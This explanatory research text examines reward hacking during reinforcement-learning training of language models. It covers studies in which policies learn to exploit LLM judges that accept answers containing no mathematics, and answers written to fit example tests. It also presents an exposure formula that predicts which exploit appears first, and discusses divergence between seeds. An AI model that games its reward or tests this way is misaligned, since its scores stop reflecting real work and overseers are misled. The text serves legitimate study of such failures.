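How often a policy exploited the loophole before training was a poor guide to when exploitation would become common. Deng and colleagues found that a policy that started with more exploitation could take longer to exploit the loophole in half of its rollouts. In one environment, the prompt showed example tests, and among rollouts that passed only those examples, ordinary mistakes were common at first and answers written to fit the examples were rare. The fitted answers eventually dominated. In the simulator, the difference comes from their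 effect on other prompts. Training on many problems reinforces a shortcut that works on all of them, whereas a mistake that happens to pass one problem's examples may not carry over to others.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

Chance has less influence on which exploit appears first when one exploit has a clear lead from the start. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. The researchers studied 14 known patterns of such answers and seven judges.

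Before training, they calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded responses it should earn per step:

$$x = N\,p\,f$$

Here N is the number of responses per step (256), p is the pattern's frequency in the starting policy, and f is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. A pattern with p = 2.13% and f = 61% has an exposure of 3.3. One with p = 0.59% and f = 90% has an exposure of only 1.4, even though the judge wrongly accepts it on more problems.

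The starting model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to the fine-tuning data at three different doses and rotated the doses between seeds. The runs in the main experiment are therefore not pure repetitions, because the seeds differed in their starting policies as well as their random draws.

Lyu and colleagues tested the policy every ten training steps. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of outputs in which it got a wrong answer accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploited pattern was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest frequency in only two.

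Differences in exposure explained some variation between seeds that would otherwise have looked random. In runs with hard problems and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge, exploitation appeared with one of three seeds. That was also the only seed with which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92, the lowest value that led to exploitation in the main runs.

Exposure predicted the timing less precisely. The researchers fitted this relation between exposure and the step t at which exploitation began:

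$$\ln t = 5.64-1.03\,\ln x$$

At an exposure of 3.3, the predicted onset is step 82, and doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset. The typical error is a factor of about 1.5, so the 90% window at that exposure runs from step 44 to step 153. This spread is similar to the one Deng and colleagues found, though here the judges and starting policies also varied.

In ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. In four of these, a rule rejected one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems and accepted 26% of ordinary responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage over its group. In the other six runs, the researchers had added only two patterns to the fine-tuning data, and exposure predicted the right one every time.

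Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit on a hard problem therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy one. This fits Deng and colleagues' explanation of why exploitation starts early when hard problems come last.

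These results are consistent with the finding that a higher initial rate of exploitation can go with a later onset. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns that competed within the same run and multiplied each pattern's frequency by its acceptance rate. Deng and colleagues compared policies, which also differ in how well they solve problems honestly and how quickly they learn.

The added fine-tuning data probably made the outcome more predictable. At an exposure of 3.3, a run should collect about 165 rewarded examples in 50 steps, give or take 13, so every seed gets a similar start. Without the added data, the combined exposure of all 14 patterns would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every one. At 0.03 per step, the first rewarded example has a 10% chance of arriving within four steps and a 10% chance of taking more than 76. Luck should therefore matter much more for rare exploits.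 Lyu and colleagues could not observe this because none of their three runs without the added patterns led to exploitation within 300 steps.

### Why an early winner need not last

The six runs with two added patterns are the closest to true repetitions. They cover three settings with two seeds each, but the seed also affected the fine-tuning that produced each starting policy.

| Setting | Seed | Exposure of the two patterns | Higher-exposure pattern exploited from | Other pattern exploited from |
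|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.33 and 1.35 | Step 60 | Never |
| A | 1 | 3.37 and 0.89 | Step 50 | Step 70 |
| B | 0 | 4.33 and 1.46 | Step 40 | Step 50 |
| B | 1 | 4.55 and 1.24 | Step 40 | Step 170 |
| C | 0 | 3.23 and 1.43 | Step 60 | Never |
| C | 1 | 3.66 and 1.55 | Step 50 | Never |

Within each setting, both seeds started with the same exploit, at most ten steps apart. The seeds then diverged in settings A and B. In the three runs where the other pattern appeared later, it had replaced the first exploit by step 300.

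Lyu and colleagues explain the takeovers by what each pattern competes against. If the judge accepts a share q of all responses, a pattern with acceptance rate f has an expected advantage proportional to

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

In setting A, q started at about 0.21. The two patterns had acceptance rates of 0.61 and 0.90, which gave them advantages of 0.98 and 1.69. The pattern with the lower rate became dominant first because the policy used it several times as often. Once nearly every response followed that pattern, q approached 0.61 and the pattern's advantage fell to zero, while the other pattern's was still about 0.59. The pattern with the higher rate could then become dominant, provided that the policy still produced it.

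In setting A, the policy stopped producing the better-rewarded pattern with seed 0, and the pattern that had become dominant early stayed dominant. With seed 1, the better-rewarded pattern survived and took over, even though it was initially less common than with seed 0 (0.39% compared with 0.59%). Its initial frequency therefore can't explain why it survived only with seed 1, which leaves chance during training as a plausible explanation. One pair of runs can't prove this, but the seed 0 result is consistent with lock-in after a better-rewarded alternative drops out of the samples.

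Settings A and B also show why a short training run can give a false impression of agreement. In setting A, the two seeds exploited the same pattern at step 60 but different ones by step 300.

### Why benchmark scores can agree

Repeated runs often have far more similar benchmark scores. Li Chen and colleagues trained their screenshot-clicking model three times from the same checkpoint. They report that the runs' scores spanned 0.9 points on their own test, and 0.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.4 points on OSWorld-G, which both use real screenshots. The model always gave its most probable answer, and repeated tests of one checkpoint gave identical scores, so testing added no noise.

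This is good evidence that the recipe's scores are reproducible, but weaker evidence about whether the three models succeed on the same items. OSWorld-G has 510 items, so a range of 0.4 points is a difference of two items. If one model gets 278 right and another gets 276, they could have anywhere from 44 to 276 correct items in common. Runs may also have few ways to differ on this task, since each instruction has one target and the reward is highest at the target's center.

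Models that solve nearly the same share of problems can fail for different reasons. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models from the same checkpoint on programming problems, using rewards of different strictness. A loose reward accepted any program that passed tests with small inputs, while a strict one also required it to handle large inputs. On hard problems, all the rewards led to nearly the same share of solved problems. But the models trained with loose rewards failed more often because their programs were too slow or used too much memory, while those trained with strict rewards failed more often because their programs were wrong. This pattern appeared with several seeds, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters.

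Zheng and colleagues then mixed the weights of a loosely trained and a strictly trained model in different proportions, including some that extrapolated beyond either model. The score barely changed across a wide range of mixtures, yet 47.2% of the hard problems were solved by some mixtures but not others. The two most distant mixtures both solved only about 55% of the problems that either solved, compared with more than 80% for neighboring mixtures. Some of this difference is sampling noise, because each model made only ten attempts per problem.

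These differences come from changes in the reward and the weights, so they don't measure how far runs diverge when only the seed changes. They do show that runs with equal scores can solve different problems and fail in different ways. Behavior that the score doesn't measure can vary even more. In Feng and colleagues' runs with different batch splits, for example, the rate at which the model admitted failure varied far more than the share of puzzles it solved.

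### What researchers would need to record

To explain why two runs diverged, researchers need measurements from before the divergence. Each explanation predicts a different early sign.

| Explanation | What to record | Evidence in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| Falling entropy | Token entropy and the number of strategies in use | Variety differs between the runs before their behavior does |
| Numerical instability | The sampling and training software's probabilities at the same weights, gradient norm and response length | Mismatch grows before reward falls, and a sampler without mismatch prevents the failure |
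| Initial frequency | How often the starting model uses each strategy and how often the checker accepts it | Strategies with higher exposure usually appear first |
| Chance in sampling | The number of rewarded rollouts of each strategy at every step | Early counts predict the outcome among runs with the same starting weights |

Runs that start from the same weights share a pattern's initial frequency. This can explain why most of them end the same way, but any difference between them has to come from what happened afterward. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, between 234 and 804 responses containing a pattern were rewarded before exploitation began. Counting those responses for each seed would show whether one run simply had an earlier start.

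Measuring rare strategies takes many samples. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses for each combination of starting policy and problem set. A pattern that appears in none of them could still have a true frequency as high as 0.075%, which gives an exposure of at most 0.19.

Differences in entropy between runs can result from the divergence. When a run settles on one exploit, its responses become more alike, so its entropy usually falls even if low entropy did not lead it to that exploit. The responses can also become much shorter, as they did in Lyu and colleagues' runs, which changes the set of tokens over which the software averages entropy. A difference in entropy can therefore be evidence that entropy caused the divergence only if it appears before the exploit spreads.

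Token entropy doesn't reliably indicate how many strategies a model uses. Fu and colleagues note that pass@32 doesn't measure strategic variety directly either, because it also rises when the model succeeds more often on single attempts. They avoided this problem by comparing equal numbers of correct answers. To measure the variety of exploits, researchers would also have to classify the accepted wrong answers.

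Li Chen and colleagues made one of the few comparisons linking entropy at the start of reinforcement learning to the final result. They started GRPO from an early and a late checkpoint of the same supervised training run. The late checkpoint had clearly lower entropy and produced more groups in which every rollout earned the same reward. After GRPO, it averaged 64.4% on three outside benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for the early one. The checkpoints also differed in how far they had moved from the original model, and Li Chen and colleagues do not claim to have isolated entropy as the cause. They do not report whether entropy differed between their three seeds.

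An experiment that changes one suspected cause gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Researchers could hold entropy at a target in half of the runs, replace the sampler with one that has no mismatch, or, as Lyu and colleagues did, add a strategy to the fine-tuning data in different amounts. They could also restart several branches from checkpoints before and after the suspected turning point. If branches from step 40 end in different states and those from step 60 all end in the same one, the outcome was probably settled between those steps.

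Logging many variables without a plan can mislead when there are only a few runs. Suppose a study repeats the unpenalized recipe of Jiang and colleagues, and again seven of ten runs exploit the test. A variable unrelated to the outcome would have a 1 in 60 chance of perfectly separating those seven runs from the other three. If the researchers check ten such independent variables, the chance that at least one does so is 15%. To guard against this, they would have to choose the variable and the step in advance, or confirm the pattern with new seeds.
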